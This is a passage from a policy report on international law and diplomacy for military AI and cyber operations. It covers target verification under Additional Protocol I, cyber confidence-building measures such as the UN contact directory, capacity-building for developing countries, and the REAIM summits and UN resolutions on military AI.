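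The organisers have evidently learned from the complaints about Tallinn. They planned to consult states from the start and held a workshop in South-East Asia, where speakers asked them to take account of the region's practice. But the partners include the US Naval War College, the US Air Force Academy, the Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy, alongside universities such as Oxford and Reading. If the aim is to persuade Beijing, an American military academy is also a more awkward sponsor than a research centre in Estonia.

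The Lieber project is the only close equivalent to the Tallinn Manual so far. Two other projects address military AI without restating the law rule by rule. The Dutch government launched GC REAIM, a commission of 17 members and a chair, whose *Responsible by Design* (2025) makes policy recommendations for states and industry. *DILEMA 2023 Conference* (2023) describes the Asser Institute's DILEMA project, which studies how to build legal and ethical requirements into military AI.

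Zhixiong Huang, a Chinese law professor and one of the experts behind the second edition of the Tallinn Manual, told the Singapore workshop that military AI needs a binding treaty because existing law leaves gaps in accountability. Paul Lie, a lawyer at Singapore's defence ministry who was speaking for himself, thought it was already clear which law governs and that the hard part was applying it. A manual could help with applying the law, but it could not close the gaps Huang described, because the experts who write it cannot make new law.

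### Acting on an AI system's target recommendation

A commander's software might combine drone footage with intercepted phone signals, report high confidence that a building is an enemy command post, and recommend striking it. What must the commander do before approving the strike?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I supplies much of the answer, and it makes no difference that the recommendation came from software.

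| Question | What existing law answers | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Who must check the target? | The people who plan or decide on the attack | How to divide the duty when many people configure and run the system |
| How thoroughly? | They must do everything feasible | How much checking armies accept as enough |
| What if there is doubt? | Presume that a person, or a building normally in civilian use, is civilian | How a confidence score relates to legal doubt |
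| What about nearby civilians? | Reduce the expected harm where feasible, and do not attack if it would be excessive | How reliable the software's estimate of harm is |
| What if new facts emerge? | Cancel or suspend the attack | Whether the system would alert her |

The commander cannot treat the software's recommendation as an order or blame the software for a decision that the law assigns to her. If she has a spare drone and an hour before the target might move, she should probably use both to check the target again. Several governments define "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. A commander under fire may therefore do less checking than one planning next week's operation.

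The answer also depends on facts about the system. Suppose it scans 1,000 buildings, ten of which are command posts. It finds nine of the ten, but also wrongly flags 5% of the other buildings, or about 50. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the system finds 90% of command posts, but only nine of the 59 buildings it flagged, roughly 15%, are command posts. The commander needs to know what share of the system's recommendations are wrong in this town and against this enemy.

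She may be unable to get it. Colonel Bagus Jatmiko warned the Singapore workshop that systems trained on foreign data could misidentify civilian objects and ships in South-East Asia, and that countries which import such systems often cannot audit them. An enemy may also have tampered with the training data. A second source helps only if it is independent. If her analyst confirms the target from the same phone signals the software used, both can easily make the same mistake.

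Lawyers cannot settle these points by reading the treaty more closely. They can say that a commander should understand the system's known weaknesses and that someone must test it before use, but they need engineers to tell them what a particular test measures before they can judge whether it is good enough. That judgment may change with the next software update.

Other parts depend on what states accept. Experts using the Tallinn Manual's approach could probably agree on a rule that commanders must do everything feasible to verify a target recommended by an AI system. That rule would add little to existing treaty law, so the commentary on how to apply it would be more useful. Some experts might accept the output of a well-tested system as sufficient verification when time is short, while others would always require a separate human check.

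They might also disagree about pace. If software produces a hundred targets a day and the staff can properly examine twenty, a commander could claim that further checking was not feasible. Some might answer that she created the shortage by choosing to strike so many, and should have slowed down or found more analysts. Others might answer that the law lets her weigh the military value of speed. Existing law supports the first answer when nothing urgent requires the faster pace, but it does not specify how much delay an army must accept during a battle.

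To go further, the experts would need to know how armed forces handle this now, but most targeting procedures are secret. Governments could help without revealing targets, for example by publishing the minimum checks they require before anyone acts on a recommendation from software.

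## Contact points and other confidence-building measures

A government that finds foreign code in its power grid may have to respond before knowing who put it there or why. Confidence-building measures give the government someone to ask. Cyber negotiators took the idea for these measures from Cold War arms control, but could use only part of it.

### Troop movements and hidden code

During the Cold War, each side feared that a large military exercise near its border might be cover for an invasion. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American governments promised at least 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, and agreed they could invite observers. At Stockholm in 1986 they lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice period and accepted inspections that the host could not refuse. An officer who saw tanks gathering could now check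 whether an exercise had been announced, and had reason to raise the alarm if it had not.

Andrey Krutskikh, the Russian who chaired the 2010 cyber GGE, had long experience of strategic arms control. Lewis's analysis for RUSI reports that he was drawn to two earlier models, the Helsinki Final Act and the later treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The treaty was legally binding, but the Final Act was a political commitment, much like the cyber measures, although Lewis describes both as binding. The cyber measures' lack of legal force therefore doesn't explain why they are weaker.

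The differences between the weapons are a better explanation. A tank division is still dangerous after the other side learns about it, whereas a cyber tool may be useless once the target has fixed the flaw it exploits, so advance notice would often ruin the operation. Thresholds would also be hard to set, because code can be copied at no cost and a small team may do more damage than a large one. An observer at a cyber command would learn little from watching people work at computers. Intruders break into government networks all the time, so an unannounced intrusion is a much weaker sign of coming war than the unannounced movement of a division.

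Most cyber confidence-building measures help governments talk once something has gone wrong, or help officials get to know one another beforehand.

### Direct lines between rivals

Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on three similar links for cyber incidents. The two countries' computer emergency response teams would exchange technical information about malware. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already passed messages about missiles around the clock, would also carry questions about cyber incidents. A secure telephone line would connect the White House's cyber coordinator with a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

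In October 2016 the Obama administration used the nuclear centres' channel to warn Moscow against interfering in the American presidential election. The two governments had created the channel to clear up misunderstandings. Washington had already publicly blamed Russia by then, but the channel was still useful for delivering a private warning.

Alongside their 2015 pledge on commercial theft, the United States and China also agreed on a hotline for problems with requests about cybercrime. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary. That was an ordinary military call, but a cyber hotline can also fail if one side doesn't answer.

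### The OSCE's sixteen measures

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 participating states, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine. It was the first regional organisation to adopt cyber confidence-building measures, and it began work on them at the suggestion of some members of the UN expert group. It now has 16 measures, all voluntary. They include holding consultations between states to reduce the risk of misperception and conflict (measure 3), naming contact points (measure 8), sharing national definitions of terms (measure 9) and encouraging the reporting of software flaws (measure 16).

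An OSCE official told the UN in July 2026 that a working group meets four times a year and that states use it to report what they have done, according to the UN transcript. Under a scheme called "Adopt a CBM", one or more governments take responsibility for promoting a particular measure. By then, 26 states had adopted nine of the 16 measures. The contact points also hold their own annual meeting, and the sixth took place in Vienna in June.

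*The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, by interface, points out that regional bodies have the advantage of often including neighbours with strained relations as well as like-minded partners. Consultation procedures can correct mistakes, but they offer little protection against a government that intends to attack. Russia and Ukraine had both accepted the first OSCE measures two years before Russian hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine in December 2015.

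### The eight UN measures

States agreed on the first four global measures in 2023 and on four more in 2024.

| Measure | What it asks of states |
|---|---|
| 1 | Name contacts for the global directory and use it |
| 2 | Keep talking, bilaterally and in larger groups |
| 3 | Share national strategies, policies, laws and good practice |
| 4 | Develop and practise confidence-building measures together |
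| 5 | Exchange information on cooperation that strengthens capacity |
| 6 | Hold regular seminars, workshops and training |
| 7 | Exchange information on protecting critical infrastructure |
| 8 | Work more closely with the private sector |

Only the first of the eight confidence-building measures created something new. South Africa, which supports the list, described the measures as simple steps that governments already take every day to some degree.

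More demanding proposals failed. Dominioni (2026), in *Confidence-building measures*, finds that states were reluctant to accept anything "intrusive", meaning anything that seemed to weaken their sovereignty or the voluntary character of the list. A few governments suggested openness about cyber capabilities, the closest equivalent to declaring troop numbers, but no others supported them. Proposals for a mandatory message template and a council to attribute attacks also failed. States would probably also be reluctant to accept Lewis's proposal that they exchange information on the size and budgets of their cyber forces.

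Other proposals had more support but were moved or weakened. China, the Netherlands, Czechia and Singapore, a rare combination, all favoured a measure on disclosing software flaws, but states dealt with the subject under the norms instead. Another proposal was a common glossary, but some delegations objected that it would take too long and probably fail, so the reports only encourage states to share their own definitions. Iran still wants the glossary and a ninth measure giving all states easier access to security products. In 2025, the United States, Britain and the Netherlands opposed new measures linked to market access.

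### How the directory works

UN experts first mentioned national contact points in 2013 and proposed a directory in 2015. States agreed to create one in 2022, although the United States and China had hesitated at first. Governments worried about the cost, about interference in their affairs and about duplicating regional lists. The directory opened in May 2024.

It works roughly like this:

1. A government names a diplomatic contact and a technical one. Germany, for example, lists its Federal Foreign Office and its cyber security agency. The UN's disarmament office keeps the entries on an online portal.
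2. A government that detects malicious activity coming from another country finds that country's contacts and writes to them directly.
3. The recipient can confirm receipt, reply, or direct the sender to a different authority. It has no obligation to do any of these.
4. If both sides wish, their technical teams then work on the incident together.

States have not agreed on a standard form for these messages, and any form will be voluntary. The disarmament office circulated an example in March 2025. Thailand found it useful but wanted it to indicate how urgent and how confidential a message is. Russia considers it a reasonable basis for messages between diplomats, but says technical contacts need precise data about the attack. Côte d'Ivoire warned that a form must not slow anyone down in an emergency, and Singapore would rather let states use the directory flexibly before writing more standards.

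The disarmament office tests the directory by emailing every listed contact and asking for confirmation within 24 hours. It sent the first "ping" in June 2024. The test is worthwhile because contact lists quickly go out of date, a problem UNIDIR (2023) identified in its research on existing directories. But a reply shows only that someone reads the inbox, and that person may lack the authority to discuss an incident or the skill to investigate one.

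In March 2025 the office ran a more realistic exercise with UNIDIR and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency. According to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states*, the exercise was meant to familiarise the contacts with the directory and clarify their roles. Canada supported plans for a second exercise in autumn 2026.

### Membership and use

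Ninety-two states had named contacts when the directory opened. More than 115 had done so by July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* (2025), and a year later Russia put the figure at 125, about 65% of the UN's members. Growth has slowed, and some of the states that have yet to name a contact have very small administrations. Kiribati said in July that it was still completing its nomination.

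The results of the pings are harder to find. The Dominican Republic asked for response figures to be shared because they would show how committed each government is. It had learned from other directories that a listed contact may not be able to respond at all hours. Russia also wants states to receive the results, so that they can deal with what it calls dead contacts. Governments need to know which contacts work before they depend on them in a crisis, even though publishing the results might embarrass small states with few staff.

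Little is known about how states use the contact points in practice, and some of what has been reported is discouraging. Russia told the July session that some governments had listed people or organisations with no authority to cooperate, and that certain states ignored its requests for political reasons. It added that these same states accused others of attacks without proof.

Germany described the problem as a recipient, saying that "a certain state" had repeatedly sent it identical messages. Its cyber security agency confirmed receipt and recommended involving a second authority, but the same request kept arriving. Germany said this was neither responsible nor sincere. It did not name the sender, so it is impossible to say whether the two governments were describing the same exchange.

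Several small countries worried about how much work the UN directory would create. Vanuatu pointed out that the same few officials must handle the directory, the contact network under the Cybercrime Convention, regional arrangements and links between response teams. Tonga, speaking for the Pacific Islands Forum, asked states to use the directory proportionately.

The clearest successes have come through older relationships. When hackers attacked Tonga's health system in 2025, its existing partners helped quickly, and Tonga later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly naming those responsible. The Dominican Republic said that direct technical help from other countries had been decisive when ransomware hit essential public services in its region a few years earlier, although regional confidence-building had made that help easier to accept. South Africa asked governments to share cases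 in which the directory itself had led to assistance.

### Russia's plans for the directory

Russia says it initiated the directory and considers it the working group's main practical achievement. In July it asked for the directory to have its own item on the Global Mechanism's agenda, or its own ad hoc group, with every state taking part and decisions made by consensus. It also wants the contacts to meet in person and practise together in the UN cyber exercises it has proposed for developing countries. NAIIS (2026), a Russian association for information security, lists improving the directory among the delegation's priorities, along with binding agreements.

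The dispute is mainly about accusations. Russia presents the directory as a professional alternative to public attribution, with specialists working together to identify the source of an attack. Britain told delegates that the directory does not affect a state's right to attribute an operation publicly, and that a government might reasonably decide not to use the directory when an attack is clearly part of a deliberate state campaign.

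Western governments would limit the directory to a supplementary role. The EU told the same session that the directory is useful where states have no other contact but should not replace existing channels, according to the EEAS text of its statement. The EU is open to developing it further but wants to learn from its use first. Germany went further and said that no confidence-building measure should create expectations, let alone obligations.

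Russia is right that a directory whose members ignore one another builds little confidence. Confirming receipt of a message takes almost no effort, and the 2021 UN experts said that it does not mean accepting an accusation. But if governments came to regard a private inquiry as a necessary first step, an attacker could demand evidence, deny everything and delay a public response. The attacker could also learn how the victim had detected the intrusion. Requiring consensus to develop the directory would give both Russia and its critics a veto over reforms.

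Many governments have tried to keep judgements about responsibility out of the directory. Dominioni reports that in 2023 and 2024 delegations raised concerns about adding a procedure for settling disputes, and some objected to using the directory for political assessments of other states' conduct.

### Are the right states talking?

Lewis argues that the UN measures are largely symbolic. Most UN members are unlikely to fight one another in cyberspace, so exchanging information among themselves does little to reduce the risk of war. The few states able to do serious damage have no mechanism for dealing with one another directly. Cold War governments accepted inspections and notifications because they feared nuclear war, and cyber attacks do not inspire the same fear.

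UNIDIR's researchers are more positive. Dominioni and Persi Paoli count confidence-building among the areas where the second working group made the most concrete progress. In his own chapter, Dominioni attributes this progress to the early focus on a feasible project. Pings and exercises had attracted little support as separate ideas, but states accepted them once they became ways to make the directory work. UNIDIR helped to run the first exercise, so it has some stake in the project. Its evidence mostly concerns the negotiations, so it shows that rivals could agree on a directory but not that the directory has prevented a crisis.

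The figures partly support Lewis. A directory of 125 states connects 7,750 pairs of governments, only a small fraction of which are serious rivals. But the directory does include rivals. Russia evidently has someone to write to in the governments that accuse it, so the obstacle there is unwillingness to engage. Lewis also writes that all but one of the regional arrangements mainly link states that are not adversaries. That seems too strict, since the ASEAN Regional Forum, which has its own cyber contact directory, includes the United States, China, Russia and both Koreas.

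His objection also overlooks the countries where attackers rent servers. The victim state may need help from those countries' governments even if it rarely deals with them, and a universal directory is well suited to this. Kiribati, which has few bilateral contacts, said that such channels determine whether a small state faces an incident alone. The measures are therefore more promising for handling incidents than for preventing war between major powers, although the directory has not yet been shown to help with either.

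### Counterparts for military AI

Exchanging national policies has been the easiest measure to copy. Under the American-led political declaration on military AI of 2023, endorsing governments should release appropriate information about how they carry it out. The UN Secretary-General's call for views on military AI served a similar purpose. UNIDIR runs an online portal for national AI policies, as it does for cyber policies. None of this requires a government to reveal what a particular system can do, which helps explain why states accept it.

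The global cyber directory has no known equivalent for military AI. The existing directory would cover a cyber attack that uses AI, but not an autonomous drone that strays across a border, unless a cyber incident was the cause. The contact might also need to be a different official, since a national response team has no authority over another ministry's drones.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed rules for such encounters in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the think tank CNAS. Their model was the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea, which set rules for ships operating close together and led to regular meetings between the two navies. An "autonomous incidents" agreement could do the same for uncrewed ships and aircraft. Such an agreement is more practical than giving notice of cyber operations, because the other side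 can observe how a ship behaves even if it cannot inspect the software.

In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel is the most direct counterpart to a cyber hotline. It partly meets Lewis's objection because it connects two powerful rivals instead of the whole UN membership. No use of the channel is publicly known.

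The channel's military value depends largely on whether it reaches the armed forces and what both governments count as an incident. A message that a drone crossed the border because of a software fault would be useful only if the recipient believed it, and a government planning a deliberate incursion could send the same message. Regular contact beforehand might help officials judge whether to believe it. The UN's cyber contacts have 24 hours to answer a test email, but two autonomous systems could exchange fire within seconds, so the people on either end would have to act quickly and would need the authority to order their own side to stop.

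## Capacity-building and the participation of developing countries

A government can act on a warning about a cyber attack only if it employs people who understand the warning. Capacity-building, the UN's term for help in developing this expertise, is probably the part of the framework that developing countries have shaped most.

### From one expert's demand to a permanent group

Capacity-building entered the talks in the cyber GGE of 2009–2010, and RUSI credits the South African expert with introducing it. South Africa was that group's only African member and Brazil its only Latin American one, according to the United Nations membership list. The subject took up little space at first. CSIS's *Sustaining Progress in International Negotiations on Cybersecurity* counts 94 words across the group's five recommendations.

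The next group's 2013 report gave capacity-building its own section. Kavanagh, in *The UN GGE on Cybersecurity*, concedes that for some members this may have been a "throw-away" to secure agreement on the rest of the report. That would make sense as bargaining, because a general promise of help commits a major power to little and gives a poorer country a reason to agree.

Capacity-building received more attention once every UN member could speak. Makumane and Martynova (2026), in *Capacity-building*, found that 68% to 76% of interventions under each of the second OEWG's other agenda items mentioned capacity-building. In early 2024 fifteen delegations, for which Argentina later spoke, proposed a permanent group devoted to it, and one of the Global Mechanism's two thematic groups now works on it. When the July 2026 plenary reached the topic, 49 delegations were waiting to speak, according to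 the United Nations transcript.

Makumane negotiated for South Africa in these talks before co-writing the chapter, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Moliehi Makumane*. The chapter is the most detailed account available, but it is partly a participant's account.

### The principles of 2021

The first OEWG agreed on principles for this help in 2021, and states attached them to a progress report two years later. In summary, capacity-building should:

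- meet needs that the recipient has identified, and leave the recipient in charge
- respect sovereignty
- be politically neutral, transparent and accountable, and come without conditions
- rest on evidence and produce lasting results
- take account of gender
- benefit the giver as well as the receiver

States have since disagreed about what two of these phrases mean. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, took "politically neutral" to mean that UN reports should not name particular aid organisations, because naming them would favour some over others. Australia and the EU thought naming successful programmes was simply transparent.

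The dispute over "without conditions" did more damage. Some governments understood the phrase as a ban on political conditions, while others also objected to tying funding to whether a country had adopted the norms checklist or implemented the norms. Makumane and Martynova blame this disagreement for keeping the proposed UN fund at the discussion stage. The principles are partly at fault, since a donor that may set no conditions has few ways to ensure its money produces lasting results.

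### How help reaches a government

Much of the help comes from bilateral, regional and private programmes outside the UN. The UN Secretariat documented dozens of initiatives in a 2024 survey of the field.

Training is often regional. A centre in Bangkok, run by ASEAN and Japan, teaches government officials and operators of critical infrastructure from across South-East Asia. Thailand hosts the centre and has itself received training in international law. Montenegro hosts a centre for the Western Balkans while receiving help from the European Commission. These dual roles have become common, which makes the old division between donors and recipients less useful.

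Many governments want help setting up a national emergency response team. A short course is rarely enough, so states proposed in the 2025 United Nations report that experienced specialists mentor these teams over a longer period, for example in analysing the traces an intruder leaves behind. Donors also advise on policy. Italy told the July 2026 plenary that it supports projects ranging from national cyber security strategies to staff training, some through the World Bank and UNIDIR. But Ecuador, which has had a cyber security law since March 2026, said that carrying it out would take institutions, technical skills and money.

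Fellowships bring people to the talks or prepare them to take part. The best known is the Women in Cyber Fellowship. The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, a network that the Dutch government launched in 2015, coordinated it with UNIDIR and the UN's training institute. Dominioni and Persi Paoli list seven sponsors: Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UN and Singapore run a separate programme for senior officials.

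Funding for capacity-building is voluntary. The 2025 report encourages states "in a position to do so" to continue their support, but does not commit any government to an amount.

### The portal and the fund

In July 2025 states agreed to build a Global ICT Security Cooperation and Capacity-Building Portal, which India had proposed. It will begin as the Global Mechanism's website and may later add information on events, good practice and available programmes. States did not decide how central it should become. Brazil wants the UN to gather everything in one place so that a small ministry need not search through dozens of programmes. Switzerland warned against duplicating what exists, and South Korea suggested integrating existing portals, according to Digital Watch.

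States agreed only to keep discussing the Secretariat's initial report on how a UN voluntary fund might work. The fund would pay for developing countries to attend the talks and for capacity-building at home. States left open how large it should be, who could draw on it and who would cover its running costs.

States also disagreed about who should be allowed to contribute to the proposed fund. Argentina, Mauritius, Mexico and Nigeria wanted companies and foundations to pay in, because governments alone would raise less. Russia and Nicaragua feared that companies, and the states behind them, would use the money to influence recipients' policies. The United States and France questioned the need for a fund at all, since sponsorship schemes already brought delegates to New York and a new fund would add overheads. The UN's finances strengthened their case, as its members owed it $760 million in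 contributions at the end of 2024.

At the July 2026 plenary, Malawi welcomed the "establishment" of the fund. South Africa was more accurate in looking forward to "further discussions" on the fund and to the establishment of the portal.

### Seats and speakers

The UN's disarmament office suggested members for an expert group, and the Secretary-General chose them. Diplo's *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations* (2025) says the choice took account of geographical and political balance, a state's interest in the subject and how often it had served before. The table compares two of these groups with the second OEWG, using the groups' published membership lists. Its last two columns add up Makumane and Martynova's figures for each delegation under the capacity-building item.

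| UN regional group | Seats, 2009–2010 | Seats, 2019–2021 | States that spoke, 2021–2025 | Times they spoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa (54 states) | 1 | 4 | 26 | 118 |
| Asia-Pacific (54) | 4 | 7 | 33 | 250 |
| Latin America and Caribbean (33) | 1 | 3 | 17 | 151 |
| Eastern Europe (23) | 3 | 3 | 18 | 87 |
| Western Europe and others, including the US (29) | 6 | 8 | 21 | 179 |

Opening the talks to all UN members brought in far more African and Latin American governments than enlarging the expert groups had done. But 28 African states never spoke on capacity-building, the subject that matters most to many of them, and neither did 50 other members. The African states that did speak averaged four to five interventions each, compared with eight or nine for the Western group. Russia spoke most often, 20 times.

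These figures somewhat understate Africa's part, because the count lists the EU separately but not the African Group, for which Nigeria regularly spoke. They also don't measure whether anyone listened to the speakers.

The most quoted figure on women's participation comes from the Global Mechanism's chair, Egriselda López, who said that 34 of the 68 speakers at the session on the afternoon of 30 March 2026 were women. Digital Watch's *2nd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026) reports the figure and adds that many of the women had come through the Women in Cyber Fellowship. Because the figure includes women who came without a fellowship, it does not show how much of the balance is due to the programme. The fellowship's political support also looks less secure than its results, since the United States, one of its seven sponsors, told the same session that it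 opposed gender terminology in the talks.

### What wider participation changed in the texts

| Proposal | Among its supporters | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent group on capacity-building | Argentina and 14 others; African Group | Adopted |
| Catalogue to match needs with programmes | Philippines | Welcomed, perhaps as part of the portal |
| UN focal point or calendar for assistance | Kenya, Singapore, India | Left out in 2022; the portal may list events |
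| UN voluntary fund | African Group, Brazil, El Salvador, Kiribati | Reduced to further discussion |
| Permanent group on law and norms | African Group | Dropped |
| Council to attribute attacks | Ghana | Dropped |
| Ban on unilateral measures such as blocking IP addresses | Cuba, Nicaragua, Iran, Syria | Dropped |

Developing countries mostly won changes that needed little money and did not restrict a major power. The largest of these gains is the thematic group, which gives them a yearly meeting on their own priority but can only make recommendations. The fund would have cost money, and an attribution council might have embarrassed any state that hacks.

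States omitted proposals for the UN to help countries find assistance from their 2022 report, but included part of the idea in the portal three years later. As chair, Gafoor encouraged this by asking delegations to agree that something should exist before they settled how it would work. They agreed to the portal this way, though its main purpose is still in dispute.

Developing countries were divided on these questions. Samoa sided with Britain, Canada and the Netherlands in warning against "reinventing the wheel". In July 2025 Vanuatu, like the United States and the EU, doubted the case for the fund, which Kiribati had backed. A small administration with reliable sponsors may reasonably prefer working with them to learning a new UN scheme. Digital Watch records that the Dominican Republic supported the fund but asked for transparent rules on how it would distribute money.

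### Is attendance influence?

The table of proposals gives critics good evidence that it is not. AfriSIG (2022), a statement by participants in the African School on Internet Governance, said that African actors needed greater capacity to contribute effectively to the OEWG. A delegate with one colleague and no lawyer can read out a statement but will struggle to follow several revisions of a text in a week. But in 2010, a single South African expert put a whole subject on the agenda. That expert was one of only fifteen members of a group in which each member had a veto. The demand was also easy to meet, so the episode does not prove that small groups serve developing countries better.

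Tiirmaa-Klaar (2021), in *The Evolution of the UN Group of Governmental Experts on Cyber Issues*, recalls that when the first OEWG met in September 2019, most of the states new to the UN cyber talks said they would build on what the expert groups had agreed rather than start from scratch. By her account, they were glad to have a seat and did not want to look like puppets of Russia, which had proposed the group. Tiirmaa-Klaar was Estonia's expert in the parallel GGE and welcomed this outcome. But it mattered, because dozens of governments that had not written the norms could have rejected them and instead made them universal. They had real influence, though they used it mainly to approve a text that others had drafted.

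### Whose politics does the money follow?

China, Nicaragua and Venezuela argue that donors can exploit the dependence that aid creates, and some of the evidence comes from donors themselves. Around 2019 CSIS offered an online course for officials preparing for the UN cyber talks. Participants who wanted their expenses reimbursed had to fill in a survey about their country's main priority and whether the talks should aim for a treaty, new norms or the implementation of existing ones. According to a note, CSIS might share the answers with the US State Department "for operations planning". The course itself seems to have been a fair introduction to the subject, but a delegate from a country that wanted a treaty might have hesitated to answer the survey.

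In a study of South Africa's cyber strategy, Buchan and Devanny openly discuss the diplomatic uses of aid. They describe South Africa's reluctance to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine and suggest that the United States and like-minded countries should perhaps concentrate on capacity-building in South Africa. Political alignment also affects where help goes. Since 2023, a group of countries has provided Ukraine with civilian cyber support through the Tallinn Mechanism, which Italy presented to the July 2026 plenary as an example of its work.

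Kavanagh accepted that some programmes push particular interests and values, but thought that just as many do not, and that recipients would weigh the advantages and disadvantages. The same article lists Russia as a provider alongside the United States, Kenya and Nigeria, so the concern is not limited to Western donors. Help can also be useful whatever the donor's motives, since a response team trained by Japan can still restore a hospital's network.

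Recipients are best protected by having a choice of donors, and a UN fund would give them another option. The fund would still be subject to politics, because it would depend on the same governments' willingness to pay, which can change quickly. Some developing countries have tied cyber security to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, partly to gain access to larger aid budgets, but in March 2026 the United States said it considered those goals inconsistent with its sovereignty.

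### Does capacity-building crowd out security?

Lewis objects that wide participation works against meaningful agreement. Discussion of capacity-building can have this effect, because if most speakers talk about training, less time remains for what the major powers do to one another's networks. Gafoor saw a similar risk and told delegations that a group under the First Committee should not take on development responsibilities, such as closing the digital divide, that it could not carry out effectively.

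Training serves some of the security aims that critics fear it displaces. Brazil made the usual argument for this in July 2026, that a weakness left open in one country can be used against all the others. Attackers often work through rented servers in third countries, which supports the argument.

Wider participation did not cause the deadlock among the major powers, which failed to agree in 2005 in a group of fifteen. The more accurate criticism is that capacity-building gives those powers something to agree on when they will not discuss restraint. A consensus report can then contain pages on fellowships and portals and nothing on malware in power grids. Developing countries are hardly to blame for that, and the help is useful, but a long section on capacity-building should not count as progress on restraint.

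### What capacity means for military AI

Experts wrote the UN cyber norms first, and most UN members gave their views only years later. The organisers of the REAIM summits consulted other regions earlier in the process. In 2024, before the second summit, they held meetings in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and one online. South Korea, the host, drew on these meetings for the summit's outcome document, the Blueprint for Action.

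Afina, in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, describes the second round, which UNIDIR facilitated in 2025:

| Region | Place | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | Seoul | 20–21 May |
| Europe and North America | Geneva and online | 5 June |
| West Asia and the Middle East | Islamabad | 17–18 June |
| Africa | Nairobi | 27–28 August |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | New York and online | 8–9 December |

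Priorities differed by region. The Latin American and Caribbean meeting also covered policing, border security and organised crime, which are more pressing there than war between states. Some governments took part without endorsing the summits' texts. When the organisers asked why, many said they preferred negotiations at the UN to initiatives outside it. The first three summits took place in the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain. The next is due in Nairobi in April 2027, which may help address the complaint that others set the agenda.

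Participants in every region described gaps in expertise, data, infrastructure and institutions. Three skills matter most for armed forces that mainly buy their AI abroad.

Legal review of a new weapon requires lawyers who know how the weapon behaves in the conditions their own forces will face and can tell whether a software update has changed it enough to require another review.

A developing country that buys a military AI system needs to be able to test it, because a system trained on foreign data may misidentify objects in local images. Testing requires a set of those images, a realistic trial and people who can interpret the error rates.

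A country's capacity to govern military AI depends on its procurement contracts. If a ministry signs one without a right to see test results or receive notice of updates, its lawyers and engineers have little information to work with. At each consultation, UNIDIR ran an exercise that followed military AI from design through purchase and use to the review afterwards. In the procurement part, participants had to decide which assurances mattered most when buying electronic warfare equipment, a swarm of surveillance drones or software that supports commanders' decisions.

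All three skills could also make an army more dangerous. Cyber aid mostly strengthens defence, although a person who learns to trace intruders also learns how they get in. Testing a targeting system for errors also shows the army how to correct them, and an army that trusts its system will use it more. Participants in the consultations had separate concerns about AI-enabled weapons reaching armed groups and about technology with both civilian and military uses.

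Withholding help is also risky, because many armed forces will buy these systems anyway and, without help, would use them untested. Some kinds of help also add little to an army's power, such as courses that teach officials to question a supplier or reject a system. Sharing training data, test ranges or working models adds a lot, and governments will probably reserve that for allies.

UNIDIR, which opened a Centre of Excellence in June 2026, is an obvious place for the first kind. It is more neutral than a single donor but still depends on voluntary contributions. South Korea and Spain funded Afina's report, and seven governments and Microsoft support the programme that produced it.

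The cyber capacity-building principles would need changing before anyone applied them to military AI. Governments can accept that help with protecting a hospital's network should come without conditions, but few would accept this for help with a targeting system, because they would want to know who might become its targets.

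## How military AI talks have followed the cyber path since 2023

In three years, military AI diplomacy has gone through several stages that took the cyber talks more than twenty years, though in a different order. The cyber talks began with a UN resolution, moved to small expert groups, and opened to every UN member only in 2019. On military AI, governments started with summits and voluntary texts outside the UN, brought the subject to the General Assembly in 2024, and held an open UN meeting on it in 2026. Autonomous weapons have followed a separate track under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

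### Summits before resolutions

According to the July 2026 Just Security essay *AI in the Military Domain*, the Dutch government started the REAIM summits to widen the debate beyond autonomous weapons, bring in companies and researchers, and give governments new momentum. The 2023 summit in The Hague produced a Call to Action, and the 2024 summit in Seoul produced a Blueprint for Action. HCSS, which runs the secretariat of the related commission GC REAIM, counts 58 endorsements for the Call to Action and 63 for the Blueprint.

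That is about three times as many governments as wrote the eleven cyber norms. But the governments that wrote those norms included some that were hacking one another. Russia had a seat in every cyber expert group, whereas the REAIM organisers did not invite it, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

Meanwhile, the United States was promoting its own political declaration on military AI. It has since suspended that work, although Just Security says the declaration had gained considerable traction among like-minded states.

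In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea took military AI to the General Assembly's First Committee. The Assembly used their text, resolution 79/239, to ask for governments' views, as it had with Russia's first cyber resolution. It had adopted the Russian resolution without a vote, but Russia voted against 79/239 and the United States voted for it.

Russia still sent a detailed paper for the Secretary-General's report of June 2025. The United Nations published the national submissions alongside contributions from other organizations, including the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the Red Cross and GC REAIM. Companies and campaigners had found it much harder to be heard in the cyber talks.

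### The votes of 2025

The Netherlands and South Korea returned to the First Committee in autumn 2025 with a follow-up text. Its main addition was a plan for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The Dutch delegate described a "gradual step by step approach" with no fixed endpoint, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025).

The committee approved the draft resolution on 6 November by 166 votes to 5, with five abstentions. Klare (2025) notes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, an Arms Control Association article, that the United States opposed the resolution after supporting the previous year's. The full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/58 on 1 December.

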